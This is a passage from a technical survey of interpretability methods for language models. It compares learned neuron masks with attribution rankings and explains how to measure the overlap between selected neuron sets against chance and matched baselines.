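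| How neurons A and B combine | Smallest set that preserves the output | Smallest set whose ablation destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | A or B | A and B |
| Both are needed | A and B | A or B |

Two correct masks could therefore share only half their neurons. A mask trained to destroy a behaviour can also easily do so without isolating the neurons specific to it, by ablating neurons that the model needs for any text. To prevent this, researchers usually add a loss term that protects other behaviour.

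Arora and colleagues compared the two directions on whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Masks trained to preserve the original answer scored better when the test ablated everything outside the selected set, while masks trained to produce the other prompt's answer by replacing only the selected units scored better when the test also replaced only those units. They call this unsurprising, and it means that a mask's objective has to match the claim a researcher wants to make.

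### The first neuron sets in a language model

*Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (De Cao, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) introduced learned masks for sets of neurons in language models. Earlier researchers had zeroed neurons one at a time, which cannot reveal the effects of combinations. De Cao and colleagues studied an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units, which they call neurons. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text token by token and carries a memory forward.

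They trained the mask and the replacement values together to flip a prediction, for instance from "admires" to "admire". The task loss was the probability of the verb form the model originally preferred, divided by the probability of the other form. They used the hard concrete distribution and an L0 penalty, with a further constraint to discourage mask values between 0 and 1.

| Intervention | Task | Units replaced, on average | Predictions flipped |
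|---|---|---|---|
| At the subject only | Verb number | 5.0 | 88.8% |
| At the subject only | "He" or "she" after a profession | 5.7 | 95.8% |
| At every token | Verb number | 3.3 | 99.3% |
| At every token | "He" or "she" after a profession | 3.3 | 100% |

They also tried REINFORCE, which samples binary masks and makes the successful choices more likely. At a similar set size, it took 3.6 hours instead of half an hour, used more units, and flipped fewer verbs.

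De Cao and colleagues ran the every-token search for verb number on the same LSTM 25 times. Three units appeared in every run, and three others appeared in 32% to 56% of runs. Of the two units that an earlier study had linked to grammatical number, one appeared in every run and the other in only 44%. For pronouns, with the intervention at the subject, three units appeared in all ten runs and seven others appeared in one to six runs. A researcher who had trained only one mask could not have told the units that appear in every run from those that appear only in some.

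Because training also chose the replacement values, these results show what the units can do when set to those values. Several of the values were −1 or 1, the limits of an LSTM unit's range. Setting a unit to its limit may change a verb's number even if the unit rarely has much influence in a normal run. De Cao and colleagues suspect that the model stores grammatical number in other units, and that the selected units only set the stored value at the subject.

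They also concluded that the selected units "do not play any other discernible role". Their evidence is that penalizing changes to the model's other predictions barely changed the accuracy or the number of units. But the sentences were synthetic, with fixed syntax and a small vocabulary (20 nouns and 15 verbs, for example), so the penalty covered very little of what the model does.

### A separate mask for each fact and question format

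Adding more requirements to the loss should make a selected set more convincing. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, did this to find out whether a model uses the same units for a fact however someone asks about it. They trained one mask for each pair of a fact and a question format. The facts included countries' capitals and official languages, and the formats included open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice and true or false. The masks covered MLP neurons and attention heads. Each had to satisfy three losses at once:

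- For necessity, they zeroed the selected units. The loss was the squared difference between the probability of the correct answer and chance, which is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for multiple choice and 0.5 for true or false.
- For sufficiency, they replaced the subject with placeholders, so that "France" might become "xx", and copied in the selected units' activations from the original prompt. The loss was the squared difference between the resulting probability of the correct answer and the intact model's.
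- For specificity, they applied both interventions to other facts in the same format and to the same fact in other formats. Any change in those probabilities increased the loss.

In formats with a fixed set of answers, the necessity loss also rewarded a higher probability for the wrong options, so that the model would change its answer rather than lose the ability to do the task. An L1 penalty limited the number of selected units, with separate terms for neurons and heads because there are roughly a hundred times as many neurons as heads. Training used the straight-through estimator for 2,500 steps per mask and took about five GPU-hours per fact.

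The models were OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters and Gemma-2 with 9 and 27 billion. In the case that Elhelo and colleagues present as representative, official languages in the smaller OLMo-2, zeroing a mask's units reduced accuracy on its own fact and format by between 29% and 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Copying the units' activations into the corrupted prompt recovered between 69% and 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholders. (A figure above 100% means slightly better accuracy than on the original prompt.)

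The other models and relations showed the same pattern. In the largest model, accuracy on the target fell by between 10% and 93%, while accuracy elsewhere changed by at most 2%. Recovery ranged from 49% to 100%. In one clear exception, activations selected for fill-in-the-blank also recovered 45% of the accuracy on open questions.

The low end of these ranges is weak evidence of necessity. Elhelo and colleagues attribute some of these low values to a conflict between the losses, since the specificity loss can prevent a mask from fully suppressing its target. In the invented model, for example, a specificity loss would push A out of a mask meant to destroy "are", because A also affects "their".

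The masks were also trained to meet the criteria behind all three results. Elhelo and colleagues tested them on two wordings of each question that were not used in training, and tested specificity on held-out facts. These tests show that the masks had not just fitted particular wordings. Elhelo and colleagues argue that they also rule out a result produced merely by a powerful search. But a search over hundreds of thousands of neurons might find a set that passes for an arbitrary target, and only a control experiment with such a target could exclude that. The tests covered only facts that the model already recalled reliably in every format, 22 of them in the representative case.

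The claim that different formats use different units needs a separate check, because the researchers trained the masks for each fact one after another and barred later masks from using units that an earlier one had selected. They repeated the experiment without this rule and got similar results on all three criteria. For the same fact in two formats, the neuron sets had an average Jaccard index of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for random sets from the same layers. They interpret this as a very small shared core with otherwise separate encodings.

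The run without the rule is an improvement, but training still favoured low overlap because the specificity loss penalised any unit whose removal affected the same fact in another format. If some neurons helped to retrieve "Paris" in every format, training would have tended to exclude them from the masks. The sets show that a format-specific part exists, but they give much less evidence of how large the shared part is. Elhelo and colleagues leave open how many different sets could encode the same fact.

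Evidence that involves no masks supports their broader point. They followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 through training and looked for facts it could already retrieve in one format. In 47.9% of the cases tested, the model still could not retrieve the fact in a second format by the time it had learned both the fact and that format.

Another of their experiments limits the claim that these units are necessary. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, zeroing a format's own units cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned in writing first. The units matter for an immediate answer, but the model can often retrieve the fact without them.

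### Learning an order over all set sizes

An ordinary mask gives one set at one level of sparsity. Anyone who wants a smaller set has to train again, whereas a ranking can be cut off anywhere. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) combines the two by training a single list of scores for every set size. Named after nested Russian dolls, it works as follows for *N* units:

1. Give every unit a score of 0.
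2. Draw a set size *k* at random between 1 and *N* − 1, and draw a pair of prompts.
3. Find the number *c* for which the values σ(*s* + *c*), added up over all units, equal *k*. Use these as the mask values.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, blending each unit's activation with its value on the second prompt according to the mask.
5. Compute the loss, which is usually low when the model strongly prefers the first prompt's answer, and update the scores by gradient descent.
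6. Repeat from step 2. At the end, sort the units by score.

If three units have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a set size of 1 gives them mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a set size of 2 gives them about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every value rises with *k*, so each set contains all the smaller ones. The updates are largest for units with mask values near 0.5, whose membership in a set of size *k* is least certain. The method needs no sparsity penalty because *k* fixes the sum of the mask values.

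Nesting is a restriction, since the best set of ten neurons may not contain the best set of five. It may matter little in practice. Arora and colleagues trained ordinary masks at several sparsities, on whole attention heads and MLP blocks. On average, 97% of the units in a smaller set also appeared in the larger one for sigmoid masks, and 90% for hard concrete masks.

The version that ranks connections came first on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public test of methods for finding circuits, with a score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. The score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against set size. Arora and colleagues added a second measure, compactness, which counts how often the model still prefers the right answer and gives more weight to small sets. The results for single MLP neurons are more relevant here, and the table averages them over four agreement tasks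 and four arithmetic tasks in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Area under the faithfulness curve | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Difference × gradient | 1.49 | 0.48 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.47 | 0.60 |
| Hard concrete mask, one sparsity | 2.85 | 0.19 |
| Sigmoid mask, one sparsity | 4.76 | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka, all sizes equally likely | 6.22 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, small sizes more likely | 3.90 | 0.62 |

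Matryoshka beats the ordinary masks on compactness, and its default version also has the highest area. But integrated gradients is slightly better than the default version at finding a small set of neurons, and only slightly worse than the version that favours small sets. The ordinary masks do poorly on compactness partly because each was trained at one sparsity but tested at all sizes. On attention heads and MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues also trained a series of masks for different sizes. These came within about 0.21 of Matryoshka's area on average, but took roughly 50 times as much compute.

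Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference as a share of the intact model's, so a set that reproduced the model exactly would score 1. An area of 6.22 therefore means that the sets favour the right answer far more strongly than the intact model does, not that they reproduce its behaviour six times as well. This is probably because the mask has removed neurons that work against the right answer.

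This happens because the loss rewards the largest possible logit difference. In a test on attention heads and MLP blocks, replacing it with a loss based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, reduced the average area from 1.67 to 0.98 and left compactness at 0.52. The KL result looks worse on the benchmark but is closer to what "preserving a behaviour" should mean.

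The learned order also depends on the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. Under Adam's default settings, a neuron with a tiny but consistent effect can at first gain score as fast as a neuron with a large effect. Arora and colleagues had to raise a constant in Adam's formula from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² before the method worked well on neurons.

### Masks compared with rankings on Gemma 9B

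An earlier comparison was more favourable to ordinary masks. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* (2025) compared them with integrated gradients on features from four sparse autoencoders, spaced about ten layers apart. The tasks were two kinds of Python output prediction, subject-verb agreement, and working out which of two named people receives an object. Masks recovered more of the model's performance with fewer features on every task. Integrated gradients recovered less than half of that performance when the model had to predict whether looking up a name in a Python dictionary would cause an error. The two methods were much closer on subject-verb agreement.

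The proposed explanation is that integrated gradients scores features separately, so it may keep a feature whose effect depends on another that scored below the cut-off. The researchers demonstrated this only in a toy example. They also replaced each removed feature with its average at the same position in the task's own prompts, so their masks only had to preserve what varies between prompts, which is easier. A reader who reused the code later reported an error in how it computed these averages, and the effect on the results is unknown.

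The advantage did not extend to necessity. Ablating the selected features from the full model brought its performance close to zero with either method, sometimes slightly closer with integrated gradients. One would expect this if a preserving mask leaves out redundant features.

When asked whether the comparison would hold for neurons, the researchers said they had not tested it. Later results from Llama suggest that the answer depends on the measure, since a single sigmoid mask had about three times the area of integrated gradients but less than half the compactness. The Gemma researchers varied the sparsity penalty to get masks of different sizes, which may account for much of the disagreement.

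## Measuring overlap and working out what chance would give

The number of neurons that a ranking and a learned mask share is easy to misread because it depends on how many neurons each method selected, how large a pool it selected them from, and which neurons both methods would select for almost any behaviour.

### Putting a ranking and a mask on the same footing

Both selections have to come from the same pool of units and treat token positions the same way. A ranking may list one neuron twice, at the subject and at the last token, while a mask with a single value per neuron keeps or ablates it at every position. To make them comparable, the researcher can train separate mask values for each position or merge the ranking's entries by keeping each neuron's highest score. Anyone who removes "always on" neurons from the ranking should also remove them from the mask and the pool.

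The ranking should also be cut off at the mask's size, so that a mask of 500 neurons is compared with the top 500. Shilov and colleagues used a looser cut-off when they recovered 61% to 93% of the known arithmetic neurons. They always took the top 40, although the reference lists had only 15 to 28 neurons. The 61% is 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, and the 93% is 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. In both cases, though, the shared neurons make up about a third of all the neurons on either list (17 of 51 and 14 of 41). The weekday result looks better at least partly because the 40 places were for only 15 neurons, rather than 28.

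Comparing the two at other sizes requires a series of masks, like the series Arora and colleagues trained. Each comparison uses a mask that stays within the size limit. Sorting the neurons by a single mask's trainable parameters takes less compute, but that order is less reliable far from the size the mask was trained for.

### The count, the share, the Jaccard index and the curve

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Suppose a mask keeps 500 of them and shares 60 with the top 500 of a ranking, so the ranking recovers 12% of the mask. Each set has 440 neurons that the other lacks, so 940 neurons appear in at least one set. The Jaccard index is 60 divided by 940, or about 6%.

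For sets of equal size, the share *s* and the Jaccard index *J* carry the same information, because *J* = *s*/(2 − *s*). The Jaccard index is lower than the share when the sets overlap partially, so two sets that share half their members have a Jaccard index of 0.33.

The Jaccard index and the share of the smaller set found in the larger can disagree when the sets differ in size. Yao and colleagues compared the agreement neurons they found at different points in Pythia-1b's training. All 21 neurons in one set also appeared in an earlier set of 42, so the share is 100% but the Jaccard index is 0.5. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the Jaccard index can never exceed the smaller set's size divided by the larger's. Unequal sizes can instead inflate the share, because a large enough set will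 contain most of any small one.

This ceiling can change how a result should be interpreted. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) selects neurons whose activation distributions differ between languages. When the researchers switched to distance measures sensitive to activation scale, the selected sets grew by a factor of 1.6 to 1.9, and their Jaccard index with the original set was between 0.47 and 0.58. Even if the larger sets had contained every original neuron, the index could not have exceeded 0.53 to 0.63, so most of the apparent disagreement comes from the difference in size.

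A single cut-off can also hide where two methods differ, so it is better to plot the overlap at every cut-off, alongside the overlap expected by chance. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) does this for input words instead of neurons, comparing those that matter most for predicting brain activity with those that matter most for predicting the next word. The overlap is very low among the top words and rises as the cut-off loosens, but chance overlap rises too. Reporting only a loose cut-off would have made the two lists look much more alike.

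None of these measures accounts for importance, so a neuron that barely made both lists counts as much as one that ranks first on both. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting each unit by its estimated effect, but warn that current attribution methods rank units better than they estimate effect sizes, which makes such weights unreliable.

### What two random sets would share

Suppose one set has *a* neurons and the other has *b*, both drawn at random from a pool of *N*. Any given neuron is in the first set with probability *a*/*N* and in the second with probability *b*/*N*, so it is in both with probability *ab*/*N*². Adding this up over all *N* neurons gives

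expected overlap = *ab*/*N*

With a third set of size *c*, the expected number of neurons in all three is *abc*/*N*².

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, used this kind of baseline to compare three ways of ranking the 768 entries of a word's vector in multilingual BERT. (They call these entries neurons, though they are not MLP neurons.) They looked at the top 100 entries in each ranking. Two random sets of 100 would share about 13 entries on average, and three would share 1.69. With one of the methods, the top 100 for Spanish grammatical number and the top 100 for French had 70 entries in common, more than five times what chance would give.

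They also report that all three methods agreed on more than 1.69 entries in every one of 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer. Overlaps are whole numbers, so this means at least two shared entries, which random selections would produce about half the time in any single combination. Chance is an unlikely explanation because the result held in all 156 combinations, even though they are not independent of each other.

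The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible overlap. Writing C(*x*, *y*) for the number of ways to choose *y* items from *x*, the probability of sharing exactly *k* neurons is

P(*k*) = C(*a*, *k*) × C(*N* − *a*, *b* − *k*) / C(*N*, *b*)

The denominator is the number of possible second sets. The numerator is the number of those with *k* members inside the first set and the rest outside it. With a pool of 10 and sets of 3 and 4, the expected overlap is 1.2, and the probability of sharing all 3 is 1 × 7/210, or about 3%. The p-value of the hypergeometric test is the probability of an overlap at least as large as the observed one.

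For the two sets of 500 neurons in Llama, the overlap expected by chance is 500 × 500/458,752, or about 0.5 neurons. An overlap of 60 is about 110 times that, with a p-value of roughly 10⁻¹⁰¹. But the Jaccard index is only 6%, because 440 of the neurons in each set are not in the other.

### Why a large multiple and a tiny p-value say little

The pool is so large that even a very small overlap passes the test. If the two sets of 500 shared just five neurons, the p-value would be about 0.00025, even though 99% of each set would be missing from the other. The test rules out only that the two selections are unrelated random draws, which was already implausible.

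*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) measures how often the same texts are nearest neighbours in the activations of two different layers. If the neighbours were random, the probability of an average overlap of 40% or more would be around 10⁻¹⁴³⁴⁴⁹. The researchers call this null model "very strong" and put more emphasis on comparing pairs of layers, which shows that layers at similar depths overlap more than layers at different depths.

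Another problem with multiples of chance is that their maximum depends on the size of the pool. Two identical sets of *k* neurons share *k*, and chance gives *k*²/*N*, so the multiple cannot exceed *N*/*k*. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, ranked attention heads for two tasks: agreeing with a user's false belief and judging a false statement. Pandey set the number of top heads to about the square root of the total, so that chance would always give about one shared head. In Gemma-2-2B, the two lists shared 13 of 15 heads (87%), or 12 times chance. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has many more heads, they shared 48 of 72 (67%), or 47 times chance. The multiple was about four times as high even though the share was lower, so Pandey reports the share as well.

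The overlap counts in the appendix to the agreement study by Yao and colleagues show the same effect within one model. The counts come from two comparisons between variants of relevance patching, so neither compares a ranking with a mask. The first compares scores based on a neuron's whole activation with scores based on the difference in its activation between prompts. The second compares scores for direct effects with scores for total effects.

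| Comparison | Cut-off | Shared | Jaccard index | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation or difference | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 2,621 |
| Whole activation or difference | 1,024 | 944 | 0.86 | 118 |
| Direct or total effect | 50 | 42 | 0.72 | 2,202 |
| Direct or total effect | 1,024 | 356 | 0.21 | 44.5 |

The last column assumes a pool of 131,072 neurons, the number at one token position. Yao and colleagues pooled neurons across positions, so the real multiples would be higher. By these multiples, 42 of 50 is far stronger agreement than 944 of 1,024. The Jaccard index ranks them the other way round, and it is the better guide to how alike the lists are. The drop from 42 of 50 to 356 of 1,024 is also a good reason to report the whole curve, because a reader who saw only one of these cut-offs would misjudge how much the scoring choice matters.

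A low Jaccard index can still be many times what chance would give. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looked for neurons that distinguish human writing from the output of various text generators. The sets for different generators had an average Jaccard index of 0.073, about 24 times the 0.003 or so expected from random sets of the same sizes. The researchers call this overlap a "partial shared substrate", but they also call the sets generator-specific. Both descriptions are fair, but a reader who saw only the index or only the multiple would get a different impression.

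Small differences in overlap also need to be checked with repeated runs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured differences between conditions of only 0.013 to 0.032 in Jaccard index, which are too small to trust from a single extraction.

### Stricter baselines

Hanna and colleagues found circuits for ten tasks in five models and compared the circuits' connections. The median Jaccard index between tasks was 0.11, yet nearly all the overlaps were significantly higher than choosing connections uniformly at random would give. They note that significance "depends on how we model a random, baseline circuit". Part of the overlap came from MLP-to-MLP connections that appeared in every circuit. Removing these cut the circuits to half their size or less, but lowered the median only to 0.10.

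A better baseline matches the random sets to the real ones on any properties that would make two methods overlap regardless of the behaviour. One way is to divide the pool into groups of similar neurons and, for each method's random set, draw as many neurons from each group as the method selected. If group *g* has *n* neurons, of which the two methods selected *a* and *b*, its expected overlap is *ab*/*n*, and the total expected overlap is the sum over groups.

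Layers are the obvious groups to start with. Suppose both methods in the Llama example select 250 neurons from each of the same two layers. The overlap expected by chance is then 250 × 250/14,336 neurons per layer, or about 8.7 in total. The 60 shared neurons are now about 7 times chance instead of 110 times. The p-value is still below 10⁻³⁰, so a reader who looked only at the p-value would be unlikely to notice the change.

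In the study of language neurons, the new method selected 2,972 single-language neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and an older method, based on how often each neuron is active in each language, selected 4,587. The two sets shared 989 neurons. Picking neurons uniformly at random would give an overlap of about 30, so the observed overlap is 33 times chance. But both methods favour the last few layers, and matching the random sets layer by layer raises the expected overlap to about 79. The observed overlap is still about 13 times that, though two thirds of the newer method's neurons are missing from the older method's list. The count of 989 also includes any neurons that the two methods assigned to different languages.

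A researcher can get a p-value for the layer-matched baseline by shuffling the units' labels within each layer many times and recounting the overlap each time. Pandey did this 10,000 times for each of eight models. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴ for every model, which is the limit of what a test with 10,000 shuffles can resolve. The overlap between the two lists of heads is therefore not explained by both lists being concentrated in the same layers.

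Activation size can matter even more than layer. Most attribution scores multiply a gradient by an activation or a difference in activations. Masks can also favor very active neurons, because ablating them tends to change later computation more. Hanna and colleagues warn that some outlier neurons have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and that selecting neurons by differences in activation tends to select these outliers. In the Llama example, suppose that 400 of each method's 500 neurons are among the most active tenth of the two layers. Splitting each layer into that tenth and the rest gives the last row of this table.

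| Random sets matched on | Expected overlap | 60 shared neurons as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Size only | 0.5 | 110 |
| Size and layer | 8.7 | 6.9 |
| Size, layer and activation | 56 | 1.1 |

An overlap with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰¹ against uniform chance is about what one would expect from two methods that share only a preference for active neurons in two layers.

Correlation between neurons makes large overlaps more common, even when it doesn't raise the expected overlap. Suppose neurons come in groups of ten whose activations rise and fall together, and each method selects whole groups. Two random sets of 500 neurons then consist of 50 groups each, from a pool of about 45,875. The expected overlap is still about 0.5 neurons, but the sets have about a 5% chance of sharing at least one group, and therefore at least ten neurons. The hypergeometric test, which treats the neurons as separate draws,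 gives a probability of about 3 in 10 billion for sharing ten or more. To allow for correlation, one can replace each neuron in a set with another from the same layer that has a similar activation size and similar correlations with the other selected neurons, then recount the overlap.

A baseline can be matched on too many features. The neurons of a real mechanism may well sit in the same layers, be very active and correlate with each other, so a baseline that copies all of this leaves little for the overlap to exceed. If the overlap doesn't exceed such a baseline, it adds nothing to what the matched features already predict, but the neurons may still be relevant. Reporting the expected overlap at each level of matching, as in the table, therefore helps readers see which feature accounts for the excess.

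Researchers can use other behaviours as a baseline without guessing which features matter. They can rank neurons and train masks for several behaviours, then check whether the ranking for agreement overlaps more with the agreement mask than with masks for other behaviours, such as arithmetic and pronouns. Neurons that both methods select for every behaviour raise the matched and mismatched overlaps alike.

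*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) uses both kinds of test. It applies the hypergeometric test to the top neurons for a concept in audio and in text. It also compares the overlap for matching concepts with the overlap for mismatched ones, and shuffles the labels to see how often chance would produce a gap as large. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* shuffles the labels that group its tasks into four cognitive domains, to test whether tasks within a domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains. Shuffling tests need enough behaviours, because with only four behaviours there are 24 ways to pair the rankings with the masks, and the p-value cannot fall below about 0.04.

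Pandey's results show how high this baseline can be. Unrelated tasks, such as judging sentiment or topic, shared 4 to 7 times as many top heads as chance would give. In Gemma-2-2B, replacing the false-statement task with one that involved no judgement of correctness reduced the overlap from 13 heads to 5. An overlap of 5 would still have a p-value of about 0.002 on the hypergeometric test, so someone who tested only against uniform chance could have reported a shared circuit there too. The original overlap of 13 is still clearly larger than the 5 found with the control task.

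The result depends on which other behaviours the researcher picks. A mask for choosing between "has" and "have" would probably share many neurons with a ranking for "is" and "are" because both involve grammatical number, which would make the baseline too strict. Arithmetic prompts are very different from agreement sentences, so neurons that respond to ordinary English sentences would count as excess overlap even if they had nothing to do with grammatical number. To better avoid both problems, the researcher can use a task with the same sentences but a different answer, such as predicting the verb's tense.

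## What agreement between two methods shows

If a ranking and a mask overlap more than a strict baseline predicts, they probably don't agree by chance. But both can make the same mistake, so they may agree for reasons that have little to do with the mechanism. High overlap also doesn't guarantee that the selected units can carry out the behaviour, as researchers have found with whole circuits.

### Overlap and faithfulness in circuits

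A new circuit-finding method should not be judged only by how much of a known circuit it recovers. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) conclude that "measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness". They compared two ways of scoring the connections between a model's components: edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the effect of intervening on each connection, and their own variant, which uses integrated gradients. The circuits from both methods shared many components with reference circuits found by direct intervention, but the circuits from integrated gradients were more faithful.

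The same can happen with neurons. If a set contains 90 of 100 known neurons, its overlap is the same whether the missing ten barely matter or the other 90 depend on them, but its faithfulness would be much lower in the second case.

### Each training step of a mask is an attribution score

Shared mistakes are likely because training a mask and computing a gradient ranking involve nearly the same calculation. A masked neuron passes on *mh* + (1 − *m*)*r*, where *h* is its activation, *r* is the replacement and *m* is the mask value. If *m* rises slightly, this blend changes at a rate of *h* − *r*. The gradient of the task loss for the mask value is therefore

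(*h* − *r*) × (gradient of the loss for the blended activation)

Apart from its sign, this is the difference × gradient score of attribution patching, computed with the loss instead of *f* and with the current mask applied. Each training step uses such a score to adjust every neuron's mask value, and the next step recomputes the scores on the slightly changed model. This is true of any mask that blends activations in this way, whatever its sparsity penalty.

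For the Matryoshka mask, which learns one ordering by training on randomly drawn set sizes, Arora and colleagues work out exactly what the first step gives. All *N* scores start at 0, so a set size of *k* gives every unit the same mask value, *t* = *k*/*N*. Let *e*(*t*) be a unit's difference × gradient score for the output *f* at that blend, and let *ē*(*t*) be the average over all units. One step of plain gradient descent that raises *f* changes the unit's score by

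η*t*(1 − *t*)[*e*(*t*) − *ē*(*t*)]

where η is the step size and *t*(1 − *t*) is the slope of the sigmoid. The average appears because the mask values must still add up to *k*, so keeping more of one unit means keeping less of the others. If every set size is equally likely, *t* is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected score after one step is then

(η/6) × (the unit's weighted integrated gradients − the average over all units)

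with a weight of 6*t*(1 − *t*) at each point on the path and an error that shrinks as *N* grows. Subtracting the average doesn't change the order, but the weights can. Ordinary integrated gradients treats every point on the path equally, while this version puts most of the weight on the middle.

Suppose two neurons among many each have an activation of 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the comparison prompt. One raises *f* by 1 as its activation goes from 0 to 1 and has no effect after that. The other raises *f* steadily as its activation goes from 0 to 3, by 0.9 in total.

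| Score, before centring and scaling | Neuron that levels off | Steady neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary integrated gradients | 1 | 0.9 |
| One mask step, all set sizes equally likely | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| One mask step, small sizes more likely | 1.67 | 0.9 |

The first mask step can therefore reverse the order of two neurons, even though it is a form of integrated gradients. In the last row, the weight is 2(1 − *t*), which is largest at the start of the path. Arora and colleagues also describe a distribution of set sizes that gives every point equal weight.

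The scores also depend on the optimiser. With Adam's default settings, the size of the gradient has little effect on the step, so a unit's expected score after one step depends almost entirely on how much of the path it spends above the average. Arora and colleagues chose a larger constant for neurons, which makes the first step agree with integrated gradients again.

Further training can move a mask away from this starting point. On an addition task, the Adam setting with the larger constant stayed close to integrated gradients at low learning rates, but diverged from it and performed better at higher rates. Arora and colleagues also ran the method on attention heads and MLP blocks with the learning switched off. The average area under the faithfulness curve was 1.33, about the same as for integrated gradients (1.30), and full training raised it to 2.06. Compactness, which gives more weight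 to small sets, rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, so training helped much less for the small sets that people tend to call mechanisms.

### Shared prompts, losses and comparison inputs

Even a fully trained mask is usually trained on the same data that the ranking uses. If every plural subject in the prompts ends in "s", a neuron that detects a final "s" appears useful under both methods. If the task loss is the same logit difference that the ranking uses for *f*, a neuron that suppresses "is" for reasons unrelated to the subject scores well under both.

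Both methods can miss the same neurons because they use the same comparison prompt. A neuron that is equally active on both prompts has an attribution score of zero. The task loss also gives its mask value no gradient unless ablating earlier neurons changes its activation, so a sparsity penalty will tend to remove it. The methods then agree that the neuron doesn't matter, even though comparing these two prompts doesn't test its effect.

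Agreement between two methods can be much weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose that 1% of neurons matter for a behaviour, and each method selects 80% of those and 2% of the rest. A neuron selected by one method has about a 29% chance of mattering. If the methods' errors are independent, a neuron selected by both has about a 94% chance. If the second method repeats half of the first one's false selections, that chance falls to about 39%.

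Nobody knows these rates for a real model, but researchers can make the two methods less dependent on each other. They can train the mask on different sentences, use a different kind of comparison prompt, or compare the mask with direct replacement, which doesn't use gradients.

### Which methods agree with which

Arora and colleagues compared how several methods rank attention heads and MLP blocks. The methods that performed well produced similar rankings, including the Matryoshka ordering, ordinary learned masks, a randomly sampled form of integrated gradients, and AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation that also assigns credit through the attention weights. Directly replacing one component at a time, without using gradients, also produced similar rankings. This is some evidence that the agreement doesn't come only from shared gradients, although all these methods used the same tasks.

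The gradient methods that performed poorly disagreed with this cluster about MLP blocks, but not about attention heads. Someone who compared only the heads would have seen the bad methods agree closely with the good ones.

The methods also agreed about most of the important heads in GPT-2's published circuit for working out which of two named people receives an object. One exception was head 6 in layer 9, which learned masks and AttnLRP ranked high, while integrated gradients and direct replacement ranked it among the lowest. The rankings may differ because other heads compensate when only this one changes. If so, a majority among the methods would not establish whether the head is important.

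Two methods can also agree with each other but contradict the published analysis. The methods consistently ranked head 2 in layer 11 very low, although the published circuit includes it as a backup. The low ranking may be accurate for an intact model, where a backup has little effect, but not reflect what the head does after an ablation.

### Seven selectors and two ends of a ranking

Eswar and colleagues tested directly whether rankings identify important units. Their units are weight rows, so the results apply only loosely to neurons. For each of five models, they pooled the rows of all attention and MLP matrices into one ranking. The rankings ranged from about 377,000 rows in Llama-3.2-1B to 3.5 million in Gemma-3-12B. The other models were Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

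They ranked the rows with seven selectors, using up to 128 short passages from Wikipedia. They then zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows, in steps of 5% up to 90%, and measured perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss) on other passages. Intact Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 10.6 equally likely tokens. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should raise perplexity only a little, and zeroing the highest-ranked rows should raise it a lot.

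The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B with 30% of the rows zeroed. Rank stability is the correlation between the ranking from eight passages and the ranking from all 128.

| Selector | Basis of the score | Rank stability | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | – | 762,286 | 645,432 | 0.85 |
| Magnitude | Size of the weights | – | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 1.9 |
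| Wanda | Size of the weights and their inputs | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 | 2.7 |
| Mean activation | Size of the outputs | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 | 6.7 |
| LRP (AttnLRP) | Relevance passed back from the loss | 0.913 | 830 | 8,320,000 | 10,000 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at 16 steps from zero | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 14,000 |
| Consensus | Average rank under LRP and integrated gradients | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 23,000 |

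Wanda gave almost the same ranking every time, yet removing the rows it ranked least important severely damaged the model. The stability is unsurprising because the weights never change, the typical size of their inputs changes little between passages, and the eight passages were among the 128. More data made Wanda's choices worse, raising the perplexity from about 197,000 with eight passages to 360,083 with all 128.

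The pattern held in all five models. At 30%, the three attribution-based selectors had low-end perplexities between 66 and 993. None of the other selectors got below 48,000.

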